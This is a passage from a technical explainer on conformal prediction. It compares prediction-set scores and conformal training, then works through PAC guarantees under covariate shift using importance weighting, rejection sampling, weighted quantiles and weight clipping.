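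Even with perfect probabilities, these sets can be larger than necessary for a given average coverage. For the input with one label at 0.5 and five at 0.1, APS adds three of the 0.1 labels before it adds the hard input's third label, which has a probability of 0.2. It does this because the labels ranked above those three total 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 respectively, while the labels ranked above the hard input's third label total 0.8. Each addition makes a set one label larger, but each 0.1 label adds half as much coverage as the 0.2 label.

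*Class Adaptive Conformal Training* (Marani, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) compared APS with a plain threshold on the estimated probability, both at 90% coverage. For networks with standard training, APS sets averaged 5.50 labels on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, while the threshold's sets averaged 3.41. On ImageNet, the averages were 7.21 and 5.87. But APS kept the coverage of individual classes closer to 90%, with an average gap on CIFAR-100 of 4.1 percentage points, against 5.6 for the threshold.

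When there are a thousand labels, APS can include many whose tiny probabilities are mostly noise. RAPS, a regularised version from 2021, subtracts a penalty from a label's score for each rank beyond a chosen position, so labels far down the list enter the set only if the threshold is much lower. Wang, Sun and Dobriban (2026), in *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction*, tested RAPS on ImageNet at 95% coverage. Its sets averaged 3.16 labels with a ResNet152 network and 1.38 with ViT-H/14, a larger and more accurate network. Sets built with a probability threshold averaged 2.27 and 1.29. In this comparison, switching to the better network reduced set size more than switching from RAPS to the probability threshold.

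Wang and colleagues also grouped the images by the size of their sets and measured how far coverage in the worst group was from 95%. For ResNet152, this gap was about 20 percentage points with the probability threshold. When they tuned RAPS to make the gap small, it was about 3 points, but the average RAPS set grew from 3.2 labels to 8.6.

When labels have a natural order, such as grades of disease, the prediction set should be an unbroken range, because a doctor would find "grade 1 or grade 4" an odd answer. Ordinal APS starts at the most probable grade and repeatedly adds whichever neighbouring grade is more probable. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Provably Minimum-Length Conformal Prediction Sets for Ordinal Classification* that this can return a longer interval than necessary. Suppose five grades have probabilities of 0, 0.12, 0.40, 0.10 and 0.38, and the total has to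 reach 0.85. The method starts from grade 3 and adds grade 2, then grade 4, then grade 5, although grades 3 to 5 alone total 0.88. Searching directly for the shortest interval reduced average length by 14% on three datasets.

### Training a network for small sets

The methods so far leave the network unchanged. Conformal training builds set size into the training objective. ConfTr, a method from 2022, works roughly as follows:

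1. For each batch of training examples, compute the threshold that calibration would choose on that batch.
2. Replace the in-or-out decision for each label with 1/(1 + exp(−(f(x, y) − τ)/T)), which is close to 1 for scores well above τ and close to 0 for scores well below it. A small T makes the transition sharp. The sum over labels is a smooth version of set size.
3. Add a penalty to the usual classification loss, equal to λ times the average of max(0, smooth size − η), where η is a target size, often 1.
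4. Adjust the network's weights to reduce the total loss.

The smoothing is necessary because gradient methods cannot optimize a set size that changes in whole steps. Smoothed sets have no coverage guarantee, so after training the user goes back to ordinary sets and calibrates them on new data.

Marani and colleagues argue that a single penalty weight λ doesn't suit classes of different difficulty. Their method, CaCT, gives each class its own weight and adjusts it during training according to how far the class's sets exceed the target size on validation data. They also tested DPSM, a 2025 method that learns the threshold during training instead of computing it afresh for each batch. All the networks in this table used a probability threshold at 90% coverage, and the entries are average set sizes:

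| Training method | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | 20 Newsgroups (text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.41 | 5.87 | 5.27 |
| ConfTr | 4.76 | 5.45 | 4.34 |
| DPSM | 2.81 | 5.00 | 3.61 |
| CaCT | 2.56 | 4.99 | 3.59 |

Training for small sets does not always work. On CIFAR-100, ConfTr produced larger sets than standard training. Marani and colleagues also report 2.96 labels per set for the standard network at 90% coverage on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Ordinary networks classify more than 99% of these digits correctly, so one label per set should have been enough. The comparison between methods may still be informative, but users shouldn't expect the same set sizes elsewhere.

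In another experiment, the networks were trained on a version of CIFAR-100 in which some classes were much rarer than others, then calibrated and tested on balanced data. Coverage was still 90% for every method, because only the calibration and test data have to come from the same distribution. Training did affect set size, which averaged 8.30 labels for the standard network and 3.03 for CaCT.

### Is average size the right target?

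If a laboratory runs one test for each condition on a list, its costs are proportional to average set size. In many other uses, the important difference is between one label and several. A sorting system can act on a single label without help, but may need a person to look at anything else. Wang and colleagues therefore propose minimising

Pr [ set has more than one label ] + λ × average set size

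subject to the required coverage. Their method, SOCOP, turns this objective into a score. Imagine that each unit of coverage earns a reward η. For a given input and a given η, the best set consists of the top few labels, and it can only grow as η rises. SOCOP records the value of η at which each label first enters. Since low values mark plausible labels, the score in the convention used here is minus that value.

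A hard input from the earlier example has label probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With λ = 0.5, going from one label to two adds a penalty of 1.5, including 1 for no longer having a single label. Coverage rises by 0.3, so the penalty is 5 per unit of coverage gained. Going straight from one label to three adds a penalty of 2 and raises coverage by 0.5, or 4 per unit. The second and third labels therefore enter together, and the set never has exactly two labels. In general, SOCOP produces more single-label sets and fewer small sets of several labels, but also somewhat more large sets.

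A very large λ brings back the probability threshold. With λ = 0, each set contains either the top label or every label, because extra labels are free after the second. Wang and colleagues compared these choices at 95% coverage:

| Dataset and model | Probability threshold | SOCOP | λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet152 | 2.27 labels, 47% multiple | 2.48 labels, 37% multiple | 249 labels, 25% multiple |
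| ImageNet, ViT-H/14 | 1.29 labels, 22% multiple | 1.36 labels, 18% multiple | 136 labels, 14% multiple |
| TissueMNIST (kidney cells), ResNet-50 | 2.65 labels, 79% multiple | 2.85 labels, 64% multiple | 4.93 labels, 56% multiple |
| MMLU (four-choice questions), Llama-3.1-8B | 2.43 labels, 68% multiple | 2.48 labels, 59% multiple | 2.63 labels, 54% multiple |

"Multiple" means the share of sets with more than one label. On ImageNet, SOCOP reduced that share by about a fifth and increased average size by 5% to 9%. This tradeoff is good if a person has to review every set with more than one label, but bad if the work grows with each label. Wang and colleagues also give a variant that limits how often a set has more than two labels, for teams that can check two at a time.

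The singleton rate has the weakness seen with the hospital alarms, because the guarantee does not limit the error among single-label sets. On MMLU, about 41% of SOCOP's sets had one label, so with an overall error of 5%, as many as 12% of those single answers could be wrong. A system that acts on them without review needs a separate check of their error rate.

### Moving these scores to a PAC rule

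Wang et al., Marani et al. and Zhang et al. all calibrated for the marginal guarantee, so none of the measured sizes above comes from a PAC rule. But the proof of the binomial rule assumes only that the score is fixed in advance and that the sets shrink as the threshold rises. APS, RAPS, SOCOP and the output of a specially trained network can all meet these conditions. SOCOP sometimes gives several labels the same score, but the guarantee still holds when scores are tied.

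Switching from the marginal rule to the PAC rule would make the sets only slightly larger in the ImageNet experiments, which used 20,000 calibration images. At ε = 0.05, the marginal rule allows 999 misses and the PAC rule with δ = 0.05 allows about 950.

### Why the score needs its own data

Trying several scores on the calibration set and keeping the one with the smallest prediction sets invalidates the proof. The proof requires τ*, the highest threshold with a true error of at most ε, to be a fixed number. If the calibration data influence the score, they also influence τ*, and the number of misses at τ* no longer has a binomial distribution.

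In an extreme case, a score could memorise the calibration set. It would give 1 to the true label of each stored input, 1 to an arbitrary label for any new input, and 0 to all other labels. With τ = 1, every set has one label and there are no misses on the calibration set, so the binomial rule accepts the threshold. But on new inputs, the predictor is no better than a guess. Using the calibration set to choose among a few sensible scores is much less harmful, but it still favours scores that do well on those examples by chance.

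The usual remedy is to split the labelled data further, into separate parts for training, tuning the score and calibration. Park and colleagues fitted the temperature on a second training set, which could be small because the temperature is a single number. Wang and colleagues used 10,000 images to choose λ and another 20,000 to calibrate.

With 1,000 labelled examples, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, setting 200 aside for tuning lowers the share of misses allowed in calibration only from 8.4% to 8.1%. A user who has listed 20 candidate scores in advance could instead calibrate on all 1,000 examples and apply a union bound, but this divides δ by 20 and allows each candidate only 73 misses, or 7.3%. Splitting the examples also permits a search over continuous settings such as β and λ, though 200 examples may be too few to find the best values.

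## How can known importance weights restore the guarantee under covariate shift?

In the two-group example, coverage at a threshold of 0.3 fell from 85% to 82% when the share of hard inputs grew from 50% to 80%. The predictor still misses the true label for 10% of easy inputs and 20% of hard ones, but the hard inputs now have more weight in the average.

The importance weights measure this change. Easy inputs fall from 50% to 20%, so their weight is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. Hard inputs rise from 50% to 80%, so their weight is 1.6, which is also the maximum weight b. We assume for now that the user knows these weights exactly, though in practice the user usually has to estimate them.

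### Weighting the source to match the target

All corrections for covariate shift use one identity. For any quantity g(x, y), the weighted average over the source equals the plain average over the target:

E_P [ w(x) · g(x, y) ] = E_Q [ g(x, y) ]

To derive it, write the left side as a sum over all inputs and labels (or an integral, if the inputs are continuous):

Σ p(x) · p(y | x) · (q(x)/p(x)) · g(x, y) = Σ q(x) · p(y | x) · g(x, y) = Σ q(x) · q(y | x) · g(x, y)

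The first step cancels p(x), which works only if every input that can occur under the target distribution can also occur under the source distribution. The second step replaces p(y | x) with q(y | x), which are equal under the covariate shift assumption.

Let g be 1 when the set misses the true label and 0 otherwise. The right side of the identity is then the target error, and the left side is an average over source data, for which the user has labels. In the example, the left side is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 1.6 × 0.20, or 18%, which matches the target error. Setting g to 1 everywhere shows that the average weight over the source is 1. The maximum weight is therefore at least 1, and it equals 1 only if there is no shift.

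With a finite calibration set, the weighted share of misses only estimates the target error. Its sampling error is harder to bound than before, because a sum of unequally weighted misses doesn't follow a binomial distribution.

### Dividing the error level by b

The simplest correction avoids weighted counts altogether. No weight exceeds b, so replacing every weight in the identity by b gives

error_Q(C) ≤ b · error_P(C)

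If the source error is at most ε/b, the target error is at most ε. Running the ordinary binomial rule on the source data with ε/b in place of ε therefore gives the PAC guarantee for the target. University of Pennsylvania's *CIS 7000 Spring 2024 Homework 2* (2024) includes an exercise on the threshold version of this result, which is that the best threshold for the target at level ε is at least as high as the best threshold for the source at level ε/b.

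The bound is exact only when all misses occur on inputs with the maximum weight. For the car that moves from mostly day to mostly night driving, b is 4 and the source error is 10%, so the bound is 40%, but the actual target error is 25%. If misses are equally common at every weight, the target error equals the source error. In that case, with b = 20 and ε = 0.1, a user who asked for 10% error would get an error below 0.5% and much larger sets.

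This correction also needs more labeled examples. With δ = 0.05, the binomial rule needs at least 29 examples at ε = 0.1 and at least 598 at ε/b = 0.005. In image experiments with estimated weights, Park and colleagues found that the method returned every label under four of the nine shifts.

A similar bound, based on the total variation distance between P and Q, is better for mild shifts. This distance is half the source average of |w(x) − 1|, and no error rate can differ between the two distributions by more than this. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) gives the example of a subgroup that makes up 0.05% of the source and 1% of the target. The weight is about 21 inside the subgroup and about 0.99 outside it. With ε = 0.05, dividing by b means calibrating at 0.24%, while subtracting the total variation distance of about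 0.01 allows calibration at 4%. In the two-group example, however, the distance is 0.3, which is larger than ε = 0.15, so the subtraction method can't be used.

### Taking a weighted quantile

Weighted conformal prediction uses the individual weights as well as their maximum. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, proposed it as an extension of ordinary conformal prediction. For a new input x, the split version sets τ(x) to the highest t that satisfies

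[ w(x) + Σ w(x_i) over calibration examples that score below t ] / [ w(x) + Σ w(x_i) over all calibration examples ] ≤ ε

When all weights are 1, this is the usual marginal rule. Multiplying every weight by the same constant changes nothing, so the user needs to know the weights only up to a constant factor.

Suppose the calibration set in the two-group example contains 1,000 examples, 500 easy and 500 hard. A threshold of 0.3 misses about 50 easy and 100 hard examples, for an unweighted error rate of 15%. With weights of 0.4 for easy examples and 1.6 for hard ones, the error rate is (50 × 0.4 + 100 × 1.6)/1,000, or 18%. This exceeds ε = 0.15, so the weighted rule lowers the threshold to 0.2.

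To see why the rule works, imagine that someone shuffles the m calibration examples together with the new example and its true label. We see all m + 1 of them but don't know which one is new. Without a shift, each is equally likely to be the new one. With a shift, the probability that example i came from Q and all the others came from P is proportional to

q(x_i) · Π p(x_j), taken over all j ≠ i

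Dividing by the product of all the p(x_j), which is the same for every i, leaves w(x_i). So example i is the new one with probability w(x_i)/Σ w(x_j), where the sum includes the new example. The new example's true-label score behaves like a draw from the m + 1 scores with these probabilities, so it falls below their weighted ε-quantile with probability at most ε. Tibshirani and colleagues call data with this property weighted exchangeable.

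The user doesn't know the new example's true-label score, so the rule treats it as the lowest possible one. This is why w(x) appears in the numerator. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) shows that omitting w(x) can matter in small samples. In the paper's example, there are ten calibration points of equal weight and the target coverage is 90%. Without w(x), the rule accepts one miss among the ten, and average coverage is only 9/11, or 82%.

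The extra term also makes the threshold depend on the new input. With 100 calibration examples of total weight 100 and ε = 0.1, the prediction set for any input with a weight above about 11 includes every label, because that weight is more than a tenth of the total once it is added.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wings. The task was regression, so the sets were intervals. They created a shift by resampling the test data with known weights and repeated the experiment over 5,000 random splits. Ordinary intervals built for 90% coverage averaged 90.2% coverage without the shift and 82.2% with it. Weighted intervals averaged 90.8% with the shift.

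Coverage varied more from split to split than it had without a shift, because a few heavy examples have a large influence on a weighted quantile. A common way to express this is the effective sample size:

m̂ = ( Σ w(x_i) )² / Σ w(x_i)²

When Tibshirani and colleagues ran the ordinary method on only m̂ calibration examples with no shift, coverage varied by about the same amount. In the two-group example, 10,000 calibration examples have an effective size of about 7,350.

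The guarantee is only marginal, meaning that it holds on average over calibration sets. Pournaderi and Xiang (2024), in *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift*, ran ordinary and weighted conformal prediction on four public datasets and found that weighting made the tails of the coverage distribution heavier. In simulations by Pournaderi with 2,000 calibration examples, the error rate with the weighted quantile exceeded the target level on about half of calibration sets. Someone who calibrates once needs a different method or a stricter version of weighted conformal prediction.

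### Turning source examples into target examples

Park and colleagues obtain a PAC guarantee by changing the calibration set itself. They use rejection sampling, a technique that John von Neumann described in 1951 for drawing samples from one distribution with the help of another. It has three steps:

1. For each calibration example, draw a random number V_i uniformly between 0 and 1.
2. Keep the example if V_i ≤ w(x_i)/b, and discard it otherwise.
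3. Choose τ by applying the binomial rule to the survivors, as if they were the whole calibration set.

Rejection sampling always keeps an example with the maximum weight, and it keeps one with half that weight half the time. The kept examples no longer need weights, so each miss among them counts as one.

The proof first shows that each survivor follows the target distribution. The probability that a calibration example equals (x, y) and survives is

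p(x) · p(y | x) · w(x)/b = q(x) · p(y | x)/b = q(x, y)/b

For continuous inputs, these are densities. Summing over all x and y gives 1/b, the overall probability that an example is kept. Dividing by 1/b gives q(x, y), so a kept example has exactly the target distribution, including its label. The label distribution is correct because the decision to keep an example depends only on its input, and covariate shift leaves p(y | x) unchanged.

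The survivors are also independent. Each example has its own random number, so whether one survives does not affect whether another does. Given which positions in the list survive, the examples in those positions are independent draws from Q.

The number of survivors is itself random, with a binomial distribution of mean m/b. But for every possible value n, the binomial rule applied to n independent target examples fails with probability at most δ. Averaging over n cannot raise that probability above δ. This gives the theorem of Park and colleagues:

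Pr over S and V [ error_Q(C_τ̂) ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ

Here τ̂ is the threshold from step 3 and V stands for the random numbers. The guarantee also holds for any lower threshold.

Park and colleagues checked the theorem on artificial data with known weights. The first of 2,048 input coordinates had a standard deviation of 5 on the source and 1 on the target, and the label depended on that coordinate alone. The maximum weight was therefore 5, so rejection sampling would keep about 10,000 of the 50,000 calibration examples. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.00001, rejection sampling kept the error below 1% over 100 random trials. Weighted conformal prediction returned smaller sets, but its error did not reliably stay below 1%.

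### How many examples survive?

Of 10,000 calibration examples from the two-group source, all 5,000 hard examples survive because they have the maximum weight. Each easy example survives with probability 0.4/1.6, or 25%, which leaves about 1,250. The result is about 6,250 examples, 20% easy and 80% hard, as on the target.

With ε = 0.15 and δ = 0.05, the binomial rule allows 890 misses among 6,250 examples. A threshold of 0.3 would miss about 1,125 and a threshold of 0.2 about 125, so the rule selects 0.2. Coverage is then about 98%, well above the required 85%, because the scores in this example are so coarse that no threshold gives coverage between 82% and 98%.

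Larger weights are much more expensive. This table shows what happens to 2,000 calibration examples at ε = 0.1, assuming that exactly the expected number survives:

| Maximum weight b | Survivors | Misses allowed at δ = 0.05 | Misses allowed at δ = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no shift) | 2,000 | 177 (8.9%) | 144 (7.2%) |
| 2 | 1,000 | 84 (8.4%) | 61 (6.1%) |
| 5 | 400 | 29 (7.3%) | 16 (4.0%) |
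| 10 | 200 | 12 (6.0%) | 4 (2.0%) |
| 20 | 100 | 4 (4.0%) | no valid threshold |

At δ = 0.00001, the binomial rule needs at least 110 examples. With b = 20, only about one run in six leaves that many survivors. In the other runs, the predictor returns every label for every input. Even with enough survivors, the rule would almost certainly allow no misses, so the threshold would be the lowest true-label score among them. A user who can accept δ = 0.05 still gets a usable threshold from the same data.

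Dividing ε by b allows almost the same number of misses as rejection sampling. With b = 20 and δ = 0.05, both methods allow 4, but the first allows them among all 2,000 source examples and the second among only about 100 survivors. If misses are unrelated to the weights, 4 misses among the survivors correspond to about 80 in the full calibration set, so rejection sampling can set a much higher threshold. This advantage disappears if every miss falls on an input with the maximum weight, because rejection sampling keeps all of those inputs.

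### Randomness and discarded data

Pournaderi objects that two analysts with the same calibration data and the same settings can get different prediction sets. The theorem allows for this, since its failure probability covers the random numbers as well as the data, but it assumes that the user draws the random numbers only once. Someone who repeats the procedure 20 times and keeps the smallest sets could fail with a probability of up to 20δ. Fixing the random seed in advance prevents this, though the choice of survivors remains arbitrary.

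A second objection is that rejection sampling discards labels that someone may have paid for. In the example with the rare subgroup, b is about 21, so it keeps only about 950 of 20,000 calibration examples. Yet the shift affects just 1% of the target population, and nearly all of the discarded examples are of a kind almost as common in the target as in the source.

Some loss of calibration data is unavoidable. If a car's calibration images come from both day and night but it will drive only at night, day images have a weight of 0 and all night images have the maximum weight. Rejection sampling then keeps exactly the night images. The day images can't help set a threshold for the night without an assumption linking daytime errors to nighttime errors.

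Pournaderi proves a lower bound that covers shifts in general. For any rule that picks a single threshold, there are score distributions for which the target error is likely to differ from ε by an amount of order

√( K² · ε(1 − ε) / m ), where K² = E_P [ w(x)² ]

This is the sampling error we would expect from about m/K² target examples. K² is also the average weight over the target, by the weighting identity, so it is at most b. It equals b when all weights are 0 or b, as in the example of the car at night. In that case, the loss from rejection sampling is about as small as it can be. For the rare subgroup, K² is 1.2 while b is 21. The bound therefore doesn't rule out improving on rejection sampling by keeping every calibration example and weighting it, but someone would have to prove a PAC guarantee for that method.

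### When the maximum weight is infinite

Rejection sampling requires the user to know a finite upper bound b on the importance weights. The largest weight in the calibration set is not a safe substitute, because rarer inputs may have larger weights. The procedure remains valid if b is too high, though it discards more data than necessary. If b is too low, some inputs would need a survival probability above 1, so the survivors contain too few of them and the proof no longer applies.

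A finite b may not exist even for simple shifts. Suppose the input is a single number, distributed as N(0, 1) on the source and N(1, 1) on the target. Then w(x) = exp(x − 1/2), which grows without limit as x increases, so dividing ε by b and rejection sampling both fail, even though every value is possible under both distributions.

K² is finite in this example (about 2.7), so the problem lies more with the methods than with the shift. Pournaderi shows that the sampling error of weighted quantiles shrinks at the usual rate of 1/√m exactly when K² is finite, regardless of the maximum weight. When K² is infinite, the error can shrink more slowly.

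Clipping makes rejection sampling possible again. The user picks a limit B and keeps each example with probability min(w(x)/B, 1). The kept examples come from a slightly different distribution from the target. If the total variation distance between the two distributions is Δ, any error rate differs between them by at most Δ, so applying the binomial rule at ε − Δ preserves the guarantee. The user must choose B without looking at the calibration data, and Δ must be smaller than ε.

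For the rare subgroup, clipping the weights at 5 uses up 0.8 percentage points of the 5% error level, but rejection sampling keeps about 20% of the examples instead of 5%. Clipping at 1 uses up about 1 point and keeps nearly all of them. By the criterion in Pournaderi, clipping at 1 is best for rejection sampling with 5,000 calibration examples or fewer, while no clipping is best with 20,000. More data reduces the sampling error but not the error from clipping.

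Clipping cannot provide information about inputs that never occur in the source distribution. Weighted conformal prediction does not need a finite b, but it also requires every target input to be possible under the source distribution, a condition known as overlap or absolute continuity. Suppose 5% of target images show snow and no source images do. The calibration data then provide no evidence about the error rate on snowy images. A user who can recognise these images can return every label for them, which causes no errors but makes those prediction sets useless. The alternative is to count them all as errors, which uses 5 percentage points of ε before calibration begins.

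## Can calibration use every labelled example instead of discarding some?

Rejection sampling gives a PAC guarantee, but it discards most of the calibration set when b is large. The weighted quantile of Tibshirani and colleagues keeps every example and counts each miss by its weight, but its error exceeds ε on about half of calibration sets. One fix is to run it at a stricter level, ε − γ, where the margin γ allows for an unlucky calibration set, but it is hard to prove how large γ must be.

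The proofs are for a slightly simpler version of the original rule that leaves out the new input's weight. This version sets τ̂ to the highest t for which the calibration examples scoring below t carry at most a fraction ε − γ of the total calibration weight, so all inputs share one threshold. Including the new input's weight can only lower the threshold, so a guarantee for the simpler rule also holds for the original at the same level.

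Pournaderi and Xiang, who had found that weighting gives coverage heavier tails, also proved a bound on those tails. With probability at least 1 − δ, the weighted quantile run at level ε has a target error of at most

ε + b √( 2 ln(4/δ) / m ) + 2C √( b/m )

The bound shows how the error depends on b and m, but the constant C is unknown, so nobody can compute a margin from it. Even if C were zero, it would take more than 56,000 calibration examples to bring the margin below ε when ε = δ = 0.05 and b = 4.

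The constant came from controlling the sampling error at every threshold at once. Pournaderi removed the constant in September 2026 by showing that controlling the error at one threshold is enough, much as in the proof of the binomial rule.

### One sum at one threshold

Let τ* again be the highest threshold whose error is at most ε, now measured on the target. The argument, converted to the scores used here, goes as follows:

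1. Suppose the rule fails, so that the target error at τ̂ is above ε. Then τ̂ must be higher than τ*.
2. Every calibration example that scores τ* or lower is therefore a miss at τ̂. The rule limits the weighted share of misses to ε − γ, so these examples have at most that share of the total weight.
3. Multiply both sides by the total weight and collect the terms. The result is Σ u_i ≥ 0, where u_i = w(x_i) · (ε − γ − 1) if example i scores τ* or lower, and u_i = w(x_i) · (ε − γ) otherwise.
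4. By the weighting identity, the mean of u_i is ε − γ minus the target probability of a score of τ* or lower. That probability is at least ε, so the mean is at most −γ.

The rule can fail only if the average of m independent numbers exceeds its mean by at least γ. Each number lies in a fixed interval of length b, so standard inequalities bound the probability of this event. Step 3 removed the random total weight in the denominator, which makes weighted quantiles awkward to analyse.

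Hoeffding's inequality uses only the length of the interval. It limits the failure probability to exp(−2mγ²/b²), which equals δ when

γ = b √( ln(1/δ) / (2m) )

With b = 1, this is the Hoeffding margin for matched distributions. With b = 4 and ε = δ = 0.05, γ is smaller than ε only when there are at least about 9,600 examples. With fewer, the level ε − γ is zero or negative and the procedure returns every label.

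Bernstein's inequality also uses the variance of the u_i, which is much smaller than their range suggests because scores below τ* are rare on the target. It gives

γ = c + √( c² + 2bε(1 − ε) ln(1/δ) / m ), where c = 4b ln(1/δ) / (3m)

For large m, the margin is now proportional to √b instead of b, and shrinks as ε does. In the same example, about 1,100 calibration examples bring the margin below ε. With 5,000, the Hoeffding margin is 6.9 percentage points and the Bernstein margin is 1.9, so the user would run the weighted quantile at 3.1% to guarantee 5%.

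Keeping all the examples is not yet better than rejection sampling. With b = 4, rejection sampling would keep about 1,250 of the 5,000 examples. The binomial rule would allow 49 misses among them, or 3.9%, which is less strict than the 3.1% from Bernstein's inequality. The difference arises because Bernstein's inequality must hold for every distribution with a given range and variance, while the binomial rule uses exact probabilities.

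### What replaces the maximum weight

The Bernstein margin above assumes that every miss falls on an input with the maximum weight. This is often impossible, because too few target inputs have that weight. Pournaderi therefore asks how large the average weight of the missed inputs could be. At τ*, the missed inputs make up a fraction ε of the target (if scores are continuous). Their average weight is largest when they are exactly the ε-fraction of the target with the largest weights. The average weight over that fraction is the tail average, A, which is never more than b.

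With K² for the average weight over the whole target, as before, the variance of each u_i is then governed by

σ² = ε² K² + (1 − 2ε) · ε · A

and a sufficient margin, for ε up to 1/2, is

γ = √( 2σ² ln(1/δ) / m′ ) + ε · (4A + 2b/3) · ln(1/δ) / m′, where m′ = m − (2/3) ln(1/δ)

The maximum weight remains only in the second term, which shrinks as 1/m, while the first shrinks as 1/√m.

Take the rare subgroup again, which grows from 0.05% of the source to about 1% of the target (more exactly, 1.05%). Weights are about 21 inside it and 0.99 outside. With ε = 0.05, the heaviest 5% of the target contains the whole subgroup and 3.95% of ordinary inputs, so

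A = (1.05 × 21 + 3.95 × 0.99) / 5 ≈ 5.2

K² is 1.2, so σ² = 0.0025 × 1.2 + 0.9 × 0.05 × 5.2, or about 0.24. If all the missed inputs could have the maximum weight, σ² would be ε(1 − ε)b, or about 1.0. Dividing the variance by four halves the leading term of the margin.

These are the resulting levels for ε = δ = 0.05. The last column gives the share of misses that rejection sampling allows if the expected number of examples survives:

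| Calibration examples | Weighted quantile, margin from b | Weighted quantile, margin from A | Rejection sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | returns every label | 2.1% | 1.1% |
| 5,000 | returns every label | 3.2% | 2.5% |
| 20,000 | 2.8% | 4.1% | 3.8% |

Here the weighted quantile does better than rejection sampling at every size. But the tail average helps only when large weights cover less than ε of the target. In the example with easy and hard inputs, 80% of the target has the maximum weight of 1.6, so A is also 1.6 and the advantage disappears.

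The same argument gives a guarantee when the weights have no upper bound. Chebyshev's inequality needs only a finite variance, so it gives the margin K/√(mδ) whenever K² is finite. For the shift from N(0, 1) to N(1, 1), where rejection sampling without clipping is impossible, this margin falls below 5 percentage points at about 22,000 examples with δ = 0.05. High confidence requires many more examples, because the number needed grows as 1/δ. With δ = 0.00001, the same shift would need more than 100 million examples to reach the same margin.

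### How many examples is a weighted sample worth?

The formula for effective sample size in the previous section, (Σ w)²/Σ w², is close to m/K² for large samples. It describes the spread of the error correctly only if misses are unrelated to the weights. Pournaderi shows that, for continuous scores and large m, the variance of the target error of the uncorrected weighted quantile is approximately

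( ε² K² + (1 − 2ε) · E_Q [ w(x) · miss ] ) / m

where "miss" is 1 if the true label scores below τ* and 0 otherwise. If misses are equally common at all weights, this equals K²ε(1 − ε)/m, the variance we would get from m/K² target examples. If they all fall on the heaviest inputs, it equals σ²/m. For the rare subgroup with 20,000 calibration examples, the effective sample size is therefore about 16,700 in the first case and 4,000 in the second. Rejection sampling keeps about 950 examples in both.

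The lower bound introduced earlier, of order √( K² ε(1 − ε) / m ), shows that part of this loss is unavoidable. K² equals 1 + χ²(Q‖P), where the chi-squared divergence χ²(Q‖P) is the source average of (w(x) − 1)². The divergence is zero without a shift and 0.2 for the rare subgroup. For m above a modest minimum, the target error on some score distribution differs from ε by at least this square root divided by 4√2, with probability at least 1/4. The proof constructs two score distributions that cannot be reliably distinguished using m calibration examples. The second has more low true-label scores, especially where the weights are large, so it needs a lower threshold on the target. A rule that chooses a good threshold for one distribution is therefore likely to choose a bad one for the other. A PAC rule must protect against the second, so on the first it often has an error below ε and returns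 larger sets than necessary.

The bound shows how the unavoidable loss grows with the shift, but it is far too small to use as a margin. For the rare subgroup with 20,000 examples, the bound is 0.03 percentage points, while the proven margin is 0.9 percentage points. The bound also holds at a constant probability, so it doesn't show how the loss must grow as δ shrinks. Nor does it cover every rule whose threshold varies with the input.

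It also doesn't settle whether a better method could avoid the tail average. In the rare-subgroup example, K²ε(1 − ε) is 0.057 and σ² is 0.24. The weighted quantile can reach the larger value when all misses fall on the inputs with the largest weights, so improving its margin requires some knowledge of where the misses fall. In Pournaderi's simulations with rare large weights, the smallest margin that would have worked was between a quarter and half of the proven one. The calibration labels contain some evidence about where the misses fall, but estimating this reliably brings b back into the calculation.

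### Testing thresholds with weighted losses

*High Probability Risk Control Under Covariate Shift* (Almeida, Bravo and colleagues, 2025) keeps every example in another way. It extends learn-then-test, which tests whether the risk at each candidate setting is too high, by multiplying each calibration loss by its importance weight. For prediction sets, the weighted loss is w(x) if the set misses the true label and 0 if it doesn't, so its average over the source distribution equals the error rate on the target distribution. A valid p-value for that average can then be used to test the threshold.

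Since lower thresholds are always safer, the tests can start at the lowest candidate and move upward, stopping at the first threshold that fails. No union bound is needed, because the procedure can accept a bad threshold only if the lowest bad one passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ.

This approach also handles losses other than misses. Almeida and colleagues used it to limit the false positive rate in a synthetic fraud detection task while keeping false negatives low. In an image classification task, it produced smaller prediction sets than methods based on rejection sampling.

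Pournaderi found the opposite ranking in simulations with rare large weights, where rejection sampling gave narrower sets than weighted learn-then-test whenever both gave a usable threshold. This doesn't refute Almeida and colleagues' result, because Pournaderi tested two kinds of p-value but not the betting p-value they prefer. One of the two tested p-values, based on an empirical Bernstein bound, adds a penalty of 7b ln(2/δ)/(3(m − 1)). With b = 21, m = 5,000 and δ = 0.05, the penalty alone uses 3.6 of the 5 percentage points available.

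### Clipping the weights

Clipping can help both rejection sampling and the weighted quantile. Replacing each w(x) with min(w(x), B) introduces a bias but prevents a few examples with large weights from moving the threshold very far. The weighted quantile is then taken at level ε − Δ − γ, where Δ bounds the bias and γ is the margin for the clipped weights after they are rescaled to average 1 over the source.

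Wang and Goel (2026) motivate this in *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* with a more general version of the rare subgroup, in which a small share θ of the target comes from one small region. As the region shrinks, the weight inside it grows without limit. A method that depends on the maximum weight then needs more and more data, even though the shift can't change any error rate by more than θ.

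The bias is easy to calculate if the weights are known. They average 1 over the source, so whatever is missing from the average after clipping is the amount that clipping removed:

Δ = 1 − E_P [ min(w(x), B) ]

At B = 1, this equals the total variation distance between source and target. Unlabelled source inputs are enough to estimate Δ.

Wang and Goel prove a PAC guarantee for clipped weights that requires a number of calibration examples depending on B, not on the size of the true weights. They also bound how far the error can fall below ε, so needlessly large sets can't meet the guarantee. They report that when the weights had heavy tails, clipping kept coverage closer to its target and more stable than unclipped weights did, in tests on synthetic data and iWildCam, a set of camera-trap wildlife photographs. Their method learns the clipped weights from data, but clipping is also useful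 when the weights are known.

Their proof controls all thresholds at once, which makes the data requirement large. For an extra margin κ, it is of order

( B ln(1/(κδ)) + B² ln(1/δ) ) / κ²

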